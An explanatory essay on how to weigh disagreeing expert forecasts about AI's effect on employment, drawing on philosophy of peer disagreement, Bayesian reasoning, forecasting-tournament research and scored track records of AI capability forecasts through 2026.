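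Schoenfield accepts only the rule about rationality. A perfectly rational person alone in a cave might weigh the arguments about whether God exists, knowing that either answer would be a rational response. Beforehand, this person has no reason to expect to reach the true answer, so the rule about truth would count against the resulting belief even though no outside influence was at work. Anyone who believes in such permissive cases has to reject that rule.

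Schoenfield is less lenient about beliefs acquired in graduate school than about those acquired in childhood. Childhood beliefs help form a person's standards, so they probably fit those standards. Graduate students already have standards and may not notice when a new belief violates them. Career cohorts differ mostly in beliefs acquired at this later stage.

Even where Schoenfield's defense works, it shows only that forecasters can rationally keep their own forecasts. A government economist who needs one probability for 2040 wants an accurate one, and two perfectly rational forecasters could still differ in accuracy. An outsider with no worked-out view on AI also has no reasoning to set aside. Like the thinker who hasn't yet entered the cave, that person has good reason to ask which forecast is more likely to be close to the truth.

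### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have also written about how to respond when an epistemic peer disagrees, meaning someone about as well informed and as good at judging the question as you are. In a 2007 article, David Christensen gives the example of two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Both should become much less sure of their answers. Neither can say "I got $43, so my friend must have made the mistake", because that assumes the answer in dispute is correct.

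Elga defended a similar position, the equal weight view, the same year. After a disagreement, the chance you give yourself of being right should equal the chance you would have given beforehand of being right if the two of you came to disagree. For peers that is 50%. The rule also covers people who aren't peers. Suppose one person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and another 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The better one is right and the other wrong in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. When they disagree, the better one is right with probability

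0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 73%

The weaker one therefore still deserves some weight.

Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that a person who has judged the evidence correctly needn't give way just because a peer has misjudged it. By 2010 he had softened his position, holding that a peer's opinion counts as evidence alongside the original evidence, so the better reasoner can be justified in changing their view less.

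Suppose the economist and the colleague treat each other as peers and meet halfway, at 25%. If their shared evidence supports 10%, then under the equal weight view the one who read it correctly has moved as far as the one who misread it. Kelly reasonably objects to this. But only someone who already knows what the evidence supports can act on the objection, and the person who misread the evidence feels just as sure of their reading. Kelly's view therefore doesn't help an outsider choose between the two forecasts.

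The equal weight view has its own difficulty with broad disputes. Elga noted that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions, and once they set those aside, they have little left to judge whether the other person is a peer. Similarly, experts who disagree about participation in 2040 may also disagree about how fast capabilities are improving and what tests of AI systems measure. The best common ground is questions that have already been settled, because both sides can see who was right.

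### Goldman's advice to novices

The government economist is a novice choosing between experts. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five things a novice can use to make that choice: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of their expertise (credentials are one sign), their interests and biases, and their track records.

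Novices usually can't judge the arguments directly. They can notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, but this may only show who is the better debater. Track records are more promising because an expert's claim can become easy to check later. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Novices can't yet check an AI forecast for 2040, but they can check the same expert's forecasts for 2025.

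The five items on the list do not include age. Training date might affect several of them, but a novice who can observe them directly does not need to guess them from the forecaster's birth year.

Goldman's treatment of numbers uses Bayes' rule, which tells people how to update on new evidence. In terms of odds, it says

odds after hearing an expert = odds before × (chance of hearing this if the event will happen / chance of hearing this if it won't)

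The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. Suppose a guru's followers repeat whatever the guru says. Once you have heard the guru, each follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the followers add nothing. Goldman doesn't require complete independence. An extra supporter adds something if they would have been even slightly more likely to dissent had the guru been wrong.

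### What training date adds

Under the same rule, knowing only that an expert trained in 2018 doesn't change the odds that participation will fall below 55%, because people would have trained in 2018 either way. The training date can affect the odds only by changing the likelihood ratio for what the expert says.

Suppose the chance of the fall is 20% (odds of 0.25) before anyone speaks, and each expert says either "high" or "low". If the fall is coming, 80% of newcomers and 40% of veterans say "high". If it isn't, 60% of newcomers and 20% of veterans say "high".

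| What one expert says | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the fall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer says "high" | 80/60 = 1.33 | 25% |
| Newcomer says "low" | 20/40 = 0.5 | 11% |
| Veteran says "high" | 40/20 = 2 | 33% |
| Veteran says "low" | 60/80 = 0.75 | 16% |

If a newcomer says "high", a veteran says "low" and their errors are unrelated, the ratios multiply to 1.33 × 0.75 = 1. The chance stays at 20%, so the listener learns nothing from the familiar split between cohorts in this example. An expert who goes against their cohort's usual view moves the estimate more than one who follows it.

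The answer depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose veterans are much better at telling the two situations apart, and say "high" 90% of the time if the fall is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. The same split then lowers the chance to 4%. If veterans keep their original rates and newcomers are the sharper group, saying "high" 80% of the time if the fall is coming and 10% if it isn't, the split raises the chance to 60%. Cohen's argument doesn't distinguish between these cases, because "you would think otherwise if you had trained at another time" is equally true of both experts. If the two cohorts' ratios are the same, training date has no effect on the calculation.

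Training date can also matter because it shows which experts are likely to have seen the same evidence. Suppose all 45 newcomers in the invented example say "high" and all 15 veterans say "low", with the rates in the table. If we treat all sixty opinions as independent, we multiply the odds by 1.33 for each newcomer and by 0.75 for each veteran, which raises the chance of the fall from 20% to 99.9%. One newcomer and one veteran cancel each other out, so nearly all of that certainty comes from the 30 extra newcomers. Many of the newcomers may have learned from the same papers, teachers and systems.

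## Are older or more experienced people better forecasters?

Knowing when experts trained can change the odds we assign to an event only if one cohort is better at predicting which events will happen. Nobody can score forecasts for 2040 yet, but researchers have scored more than 200,000 forecasts about politics and economics. Years of experience were a poor predictor of accuracy, and hardly anyone has tested whether age predicts it.

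### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports 28,000 predictions. The counts probably differ because each question had three possible outcomes, so 28,000 questions would produce about 84,000 probabilities.

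One typical question was whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Experts divided ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely each seemed, a method Collins describes in *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock then measured the experts' calibration and their discrimination, also called resolution. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same.

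Swedroe, in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, summarizes Tetlock's finding that a doctorate, policy experience, access to classified information, and years in a line of work made virtually no difference to forecasters' accuracy. With 284 experts, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so Tetlock could have missed a weak link. The comparison also covers only people who were already experts. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Some knowledge clearly helps, but its benefits seem to run out early in a career.

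Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, report that experts whose views officials, businesses and journalists sought more often tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). Famous experts are often senior, but this is also a reason to discount a famous 30-year-old's forecasts.

Tetlock's best-known finding is that "foxes," who draw on many small ideas and accept ambiguity, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs," who explain most things with one big idea. The correlation between thinking style and calibration was 0.30 to 0.35. The relationship was much weaker in the later tournament that Atanasov and Himmelstein analyzed, where being a fox had a correlation of only 0.08 with accuracy.

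That failure is less decisive than it looks, because answers to the tournament's ten fox-hedgehog questions barely agreed with one another. They scored 0.31 on a consistency scale where 1 is perfect. That much noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.30 to about 0.17 (0.30 × √0.31). The estimate of 0.08, from 311 people, has a margin of error of about 0.11, so it can't quite rule out 0.17. Atanasov and Himmelstein also suspect that people learn which answers to a well-known questionnaire make them look good.

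### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament. Five university groups recruited forecasters and competed to answer the same questions most accurately. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead, beat the others in each of the first two years. Each year it put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams, which is where the word "superforecaster" comes from.

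Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the project's volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. The questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012, stayed open for 109 days on average. On a Brier scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), the average volunteer scored 0.30. Someone who rated every outcome equally likely would have scored 0.53.

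The table shows how strongly various characteristics went with accuracy. A positive number means that people with more of the characteristic were more accurate.

| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Revising forecasts often | 0.49 | 24% |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
| Spending longer on a question before forecasting | 0.30 | 9% |
| Score on a test of pattern puzzles | 0.23 | 5% |
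| Score on tests of political knowledge | 0.18 to 0.20 | 3% to 4% |
| An hour or so of training in probability | 0.17 | 3% |
| Open-mindedness, by questionnaire | 0.10 | 1% |

The project randomly assigned people to teams and training (Mellers 2014), so those two very likely caused the improvement. The link with frequent revision, in the top row, is harder to interpret. It disappeared when Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, so much of the advantage came from using later news, which a one-off survey wouldn't capture.

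Mellers and colleagues, whose volunteers averaged 36 years old, didn't test whether age predicted accuracy, but their other results hint that it might make little difference overall. Scores on pattern puzzles tend to fall with age, while general knowledge tends to hold up or grow. In a model that included both intelligence and political knowledge, an extra standard deviation of intelligence improved accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, and an extra standard deviation of political knowledge improved it by 0.15. If, hypothetically, 60-year-olds scored a full standard deviation lower than 30-year-olds on the puzzles and a full standard deviation higher on knowledge, they would be only 0.03 standard deviations less accurate.

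Most of the superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' economic survey were 45 or older. This doesn't show that older people forecast better, because someone who became a superforecaster at 36 during the tournament would be close to 50 by now.

### Experience and status

Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations from 16 studies of what predicts forecasting accuracy. None is for age or years of experience, and the closest measures are credentials and publications.

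Education predicted accuracy slightly among volunteers in a later intelligence tournament (0.13) but not among people recruited through an online job site (0.03). In the Good Judgment Project, having an advanced degree didn't predict accuracy (0.01), possibly in part because everybody there had a bachelor's degree, and a characteristic can't predict much when people barely differ on it.

The h-index, a count of a researcher's well-cited papers, is closer to a measure of seniority because it can only rise over a career. Its correlation with forecasting accuracy was 0.00 in a study of clinical trials and 0.15 in another life sciences study. In the clinical trials study, physicians who had worked on a trial predicted its results slightly less accurately than outside observers did, though the difference could be due to chance. This is a reason not to assume that the people who build AI systems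 are the best judges of how well their own projects will go.

Stock analysts provide a more direct test, because they forecast company profits every quarter and their careers are easy to follow. Michael Clement's 1999 study found that more experienced analysts and those at larger firms were more accurate. Jacob, Lys and Neale (1999), in *Expertise in Forecasting Performance of Security Analysts*, asked whether practice was the cause. They found that experience was associated with accuracy, but the association disappeared once they accounted for each analyst's aptitude for forecasting a particular company.

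The likely explanation is that better analysts last longer, as better inflation forecasters do. Suppose that half of 100 new analysts are typically off by 8% and the other half by 12%, for an average of 10%. Five years later, 40 of the good ones and 15 of the weak ones are still in the job. The survivors' average error is

(40 × 8% + 15 × 12%) / 55 ≈ 9.1%

They look better than a new class of recruits, though nobody has learned anything.

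An investor choosing between two analysts can expect the more experienced one to forecast better, whether because analysts improve with practice or because poor forecasters leave the profession. Experience in AI doesn't justify the same trust in long-range forecasts, because feedback comes too slowly for the field to weed out people who make poor ones.

Experience can also do harm. Pandes (2013) found that experienced analysts were more overconfident than inexperienced ones, particularly about companies with very uncertain prospects. But experienced analysts are less easily misled when a company's reported profits far exceed its cash flow, a gap that tends to reverse predictably. So experienced forecasters seem to do better when the same problem recurs and worse when the outcome is very uncertain. Lamont's finding that established economic forecasters were less accurate fits the pattern for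 uncertain outcomes, but Stark's conflicting result makes it shaky evidence.

### When does experience teach?

Daniel Kahneman spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose snap judgments were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that people develop skilled intuition only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and they have a chance to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler set a stricter second condition in *Expertise in Decision Making*, requiring immediate and accurate feedback.

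A nurse in a neonatal ward meets both conditions. Babies developing an infection show early signs, and blood tests soon reveal whether the nurse was right. A stock picker fails the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same category and think Tetlock's experts failed because the task was impossible.

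Skill can also be uneven within one job, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may judge hard figures well and signs of fraud badly. People can't tell a skilled hunch from a bad one by feel, so a veteran's confidence is no evidence of skill. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between participants' accuracy and their self-rated expertise was 0.00.

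Forecasters who predict next year's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to test AI systems, get excellent feedback, because the score is a number and is known within a year. The environment is only fairly regular, since scores often follow a trend for a while but a new training method can break it. Predicting forty benchmark scores also gives a forecaster less practice than forty independent predictions would, because one unusually strong new system can raise all forty scores at once.

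People don't need decades to learn from quick feedback. The Monkey Cage's *Experimental Analysis* (2012) describes an experiment in which 308 people made weekly predictions, including some about the Dow Jones stock index. Those who saw their error from the previous week, or how often changes of various sizes had happened in the past year, were 10 to 15 percent more accurate than those who saw neither. A researcher who has forecast benchmarks and checked the results for three years has probably learned more about that task than one who has worked in AI for thirty years without doing so.

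When forecasting social effects decades ahead, however, veterans have had almost as little useful practice as newcomers. A forecast made now for 2040 takes fourteen years to settle, so a 40-year career has room for only two such forecasts in succession, which is far too few to learn from. Forecasters can also help to bring about what they predict. An executive who forecasts rapid progress, raises billions on that forecast and then sees rapid progress will feel vindicated, but may have learned little about forecasting.

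Some influences on employment in 2040 are predictable, though. Everyone who will be 16 or older that year has already been born, so a labor economist can predict quite well how aging will affect labor force participation. Experience with past recessions and retirements may help a lot with that prediction. Nobody has comparable experience with how AI that surpasses people at most tasks would affect employment. The same economist may therefore deserve trust on the effects of aging and no special trust on the effects of AI.

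Kahneman and Klein may be too pessimistic about long-term forecasting, since they were writing about intuition, and forecasters can also use base rates and calculation. There is little good evidence on the question. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that looked into long-range forecasting, notes that proper experiments would take at least ten years and that most arguments on either side are anecdotal.

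### How much is a track record worth?

Correlations are hard to turn into practical advice, but there is a simple conversion. Suppose you have to choose between two forecasters and know only one thing about them, such as which of them scored higher on a test. If that characteristic and accuracy both roughly follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the forecaster it favors is the more accurate of the two with probability

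1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

With *r* = 0, the chance is 50%. The table shows the formula's results for the correlations above and some others that Atanasov and Himmelstein report.

| What you know about the two forecasters | Correlation with accuracy | Chance that the favored one is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Who has more years of experience (Tetlock's experts) | About 0 | About 50% |
| Who rates their own expertise higher | 0.00 | 50% |
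| Who has more education | 0.01 to 0.13 | 50% to 54% |
| Who has the higher h-index | 0.00 to 0.15 | 50% to 55% |
| Who does better on reasoning tests | 0.15 to 0.30 | 55% to 60% |
| Who forecast better last season | 0.37 to 0.44 | 62% to 65% |
| Who forecast better on other questions from the same period | 0.75 | 77% |

When no track record is available, neither seniority nor youth justifies giving a forecaster extra weight. In a field that weeds out bad forecasters, a cautious reader might give a veteran a 52% or 53% chance of being the more accurate of two forecasters, but that would barely change a combined estimate. A track record does justify meaningful extra weight, although the better of two forecasters in one season does worse than the other in the next more than a third of the time. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* suggests that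 volunteers' declining enthusiasm explains some of the year-to-year change, in which case skill is steadier than these figures imply.

A short record can separate good forecasters from bad ones, but identifying the very best is harder. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) used simulations to show that 64 matches were too few to identify the top forecasters, because luck could explain anyone's result.

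A track record on other subjects or on shorter-term forecasts is less informative but still useful. Among Tetlock's experts, calibration within their specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it, and short-term calibration correlated at 0.53 with long-term calibration. By the same formula, these correspond to about 63% and 68%. But Tetlock's long-term questions looked only a few years ahead, so the second figure is probably too high for forecasts about 2040.

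Tests can help identify good forecasters before they have a track record. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that tests of reasoning were useful at the start of a tournament, but past accuracy became the better guide as scored forecasts accumulated. The Forecasting Research Institute has since developed a short test for people without a record, which Telling the Future describes in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

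Another substitute is to score people by how close they come to the group's combined forecast. This works surprisingly well in tournaments, where the correlation with accuracy on other questions was 0.60. But it would be a bad way to judge between cohorts, because it would give better scores to whichever cohort sent in more replies. In the invented example, 45 younger experts say 40% and 15 older ones say 10%, so the average is 32.5%. The younger group is 7.5 points from the average and the older group is 22.5 points from it, which makes the older group's squared error nine times as large. If the headcounts were reversed, the younger group's squared error would be nine times as large instead.

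Reputation can't replace scored forecasts either. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, and that forecasters who miss can always say the event almost happened or will happen later. A veteran known for predicting deep learning, or a young researcher known for predicting chatbots, may have made many other predictions that nobody wrote down. To compare them fairly, someone would have to score both on the same questions about AI, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament set out to do for experts and superforecasters in 2022.

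## Whose forecasts about AI have been right so far?

The tournament and several surveys asked for dated forecasts about AI, and events have now settled some of them. The record is still short, and early in 2026 Sarma and colleagues cited the lack of resolved forecasts as a reason to call AI forecasting immature. Since about 2022, experts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI systems' abilities would improve. Far fewer forecasts about the economy can be checked so far.

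| Who forecast, and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | About 9 of 32 tasks feasible for AI by early 2023 | About 10 were |
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI routinely proves new theorems fit for top journals: 10% chance by 2026, 50% by 2066 | AI produced its first clear example by May 2026, and more followed |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Even odds only in the late 2040s or after that AI can solve a famous open problem in mathematics by itself | AI systems solved problems of this kind in 2026 |
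| Superforecasters and subject experts, 2022 | On average, a 9.7% and a 24.6% chance of the progress AI made on four tests | It happened by mid-2025 |
| A panel of AI experts, 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| The same panel, late 2025 | Best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 33% soon after the survey closed |
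| Mostly junior followers of AI, around the start of 2025 | Scores on five AI tests at the end of 2025 | Close on two, too low on two, too high on one |
| The same people | $16 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |

### The AI Impacts milestones

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how soon AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year of choosing to. Respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with events up to February 2023 and gave them a Brier score of 0.21. Some judgments about which tasks were feasible were subjective, and Levermore thought the number could be anywhere from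 7 to 15.

Errors in opposite directions canceled out in the total. The researchers had given eight of the tasks at least an even chance of happening by then, but only four had happened. The other four were laundry and three game-playing tasks. AI could already do six tasks that the researchers had put ten years away, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions.

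Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would happen, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The researchers' 0.21 is hardly better. They had a good idea of how much progress to expect but not much idea of where it would come. (Levermore mostly rounded their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which probably cost them a little.)

Levermore also tried shifting all the researchers' dates. They would have scored 0.27 if they had said everything would take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had said it would come 1.5 times as fast. So over those years, a cohort much more bullish or much more skeptical than the median about everything would have done worse.

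*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers answered some of the questions from the 2016 survey. They gave AI an even chance of folding laundry by 2026, two years later than the 2016 group had, and an even chance of transcribing speech by late 2024, nearly two years earlier. Both changes were in the right direction, though according to Levermore even the earlier date for speech was too late.

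The next two surveys did worse. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare. In *Through a glass darkly*, Alexander (2023) concluded that the 2022 respondents often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached. AI Impacts had kept all of the 2016 tasks, including any that AI could already do, so some of those answers were wrong about what AI could do at the time.

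The biggest miss was in mathematics. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could either prove theorems worth publishing in top journals or solve a famous open problem. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with ChatGPT's release in between, the typical date for the novel moved about six years closer. The date for the theorems didn't move at all. Respondents apparently put the open problem a little later than high-level machine intelligence itself, which they expected by 2047. (This isn't a contradiction, since a machine could outdo every human worker and still fail at a problem that has defeated them all.)

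In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (May 2026), a mathematician wrote that they would have recommended AI's disproof of this well-known geometry conjecture for the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it, and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed papers in which AI did substantial work and counted 717 named open problems, of which only 103 were still open and 93 were partly solved. A language model assigned those labels from the papers' own descriptions, and many of the problems are minor, but the number suggests that AI now solves open problems routinely.

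AI then made progress on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math questions that carry a million dollars each. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about ten thousand AI agents had spent 88 hours producing a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof covers versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, not the version most people have in mind. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, still said the problem "has apparently been settled". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later.

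The survey wording leaves some room for argument. Its theorem milestone requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, so a strict judge might say that AI hasn't fully met it. The open-problem milestone sounds harder and allows no human input after the problem is set, but the respondents' dates for it were still about two decades too late.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

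The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament over four months in 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and deliberated in four stages. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The arguments did little to reduce the disagreement between the two groups.

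The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse. Individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

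The results on the four AI questions look different from that overall tie. Three of the questions were about language models' scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level it reached in July 2025.

| Question | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | Experts' probability |
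|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are the chances of progress at least as fast as what happened, a calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions, because progress would be faster than expected about half the time. Both groups were well below 50%, the superforecasters much more so.

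How much should this raise anyone's trust in the experts? On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome between 2 and 4 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios, as Bayes' rule allows for independent questions, gives

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

But the same general improvement in language models raised all four results, so a fair ratio is probably closer to 3 than to 65.

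The climate questions are another reason for caution, because both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had said $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median was 60 times the actual amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

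The institute also found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Picking out the most accurate participants therefore doesn't favor either side of the long-run dispute.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of experts that the same institute now runs. The survey started in June 2025 with 339 people, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their forecasts in writing.

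Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy people gave similar forecasts on average. Individuals disagreed much more. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of the experts gave at most about a 30% chance by 2040 and another quarter at least 81%. The median expert, at 60%, was on the right side of even, but the proof came when only about a tenth of the time to 2040 had passed. If the chance of success were the same every year, the probability of seeing it that early would be

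1 − (1 − chance by 2040)^(1/10)

| | Chance given by 2040 | Brier score | Implied chance by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 30% | 0.49 | 3.5% |
| Median expert | 60% | 0.16 | 9% |
| Upper quartile | 81% | 0.04 | 15% |

The upper quartile's Brier scores look excellent, but even these experts would have been surprised by how early success came, and more so if they thought it would become more likely as AI improved. When a question has a distant deadline, forecasters can score well by correctly predicting that something will happen, even if they are wrong about how soon.

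The clearest early miss came from the fourth survey, in November and December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. But the test was small. According to a reader's comment under the report, it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the previous leaders had solved one each.

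The median expert also expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. AI has almost certainly passed that score already. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier.

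Murphy and colleagues contrast their panel with the leaders of AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the panel thought that was too soon. It is too early to settle the dispute because 2029 is three years away, but when the panel has been wrong so far, it has mostly underestimated the pace of progress, as the company leaders would have predicted.

### A survey of mostly junior forecasters

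Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the 421 responses. About 73% of the forecasters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Of these records, this one comes closest to sampling a single career cohort, although the participants were also volunteers who followed a particular newsletter.

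| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

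These are good forecasts, and better than those of the more eminent people in the tournament and on the panel. The forecasters' youth may not explain the difference, because they looked only one year ahead and had recent scores to start from, whereas the tournament's participants looked about three years ahead, past the arrival of ChatGPT. Nobody gave the same questions to a comparable group of veterans. Within the survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were no more accurate. The more skeptical group did very slightly better, which could be chance.

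The same forecasters did worse on questions that went beyond test scores. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for AI that acts autonomously. All three ratings went up, so the forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than if they had said 50% each time. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

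Their most interesting error was on revenue, where their forecast was too low by almost half even though they were some of the most bullish people on AI. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion, so revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year. Many respondents had reasoned from growth of two or three times a year, so a better starting figure would have closed only part of the gap.

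Individuals sometimes have impressive records too. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* judged 7 of its 9 claims about 2022 completely correct, along with 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. That is remarkable for a story its author didn't offer as a set of firm predictions, though the story is famous largely because it held up.

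### Capabilities and economic effects

Revenue mainly measures how much customers pay for AI, and it doesn't show how much more they produce with it. The $30.4 billion is about 0.1% of yearly US output.

The economist Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These increases come from spending on AI and would show up even if the finished data centers sat idle. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

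In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, near the bottom of the range of growth rates over the past two years. AI may still have had a modest effect, since productivity might have grown even more slowly without it, but there was no obvious surge in the year that AI was solving some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

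This doesn't show that skeptics about AI's economic effects were right, since almost none of their forecasts can be checked yet either. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study, for example, were forecasting 2030 and 2050.

People who were right about capabilities won't necessarily be right about the economy, as the invented example shows. As before, each forecast is the chance of rapid progress multiplied by the chance that participation then falls below 55%. Suppose everyone now learns that progress has been rapid.

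| What the groups disagree about | Younger group, before | Older group, before | Younger group, after | Older group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 50% × 80% = 40% | 12.5% × 80% = 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Effects | 50% × 80% = 40% | 50% × 20% = 10% | 80% | 20% |

A run of AI breakthroughs can end one dispute between cohorts and widen another. In the first row, the younger group deserves credit for foreseeing the progress, and the older group should fully adopt its view. In the second, both groups gave rapid progress the same chance, so its arrival is not evidence for either side, and the gap between them doubles from 30 points to 60.

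Forecasting benchmarks and forecasting employment probably take different skills too. A person can forecast a benchmark well by looking at past scores and knowing that labs will train for it. Epoch AI points out that even a benchmark built to resemble AI research, such as RE-Bench, has tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike the sprawling projects researchers work on. Predicting employment requires knowing how fast companies reorganize, what laws allow and whether displaced workers find other jobs. In the tournament, a rule that predicted no change beat most people on slow-moving quantities, and labor force participation is one of those, though the rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

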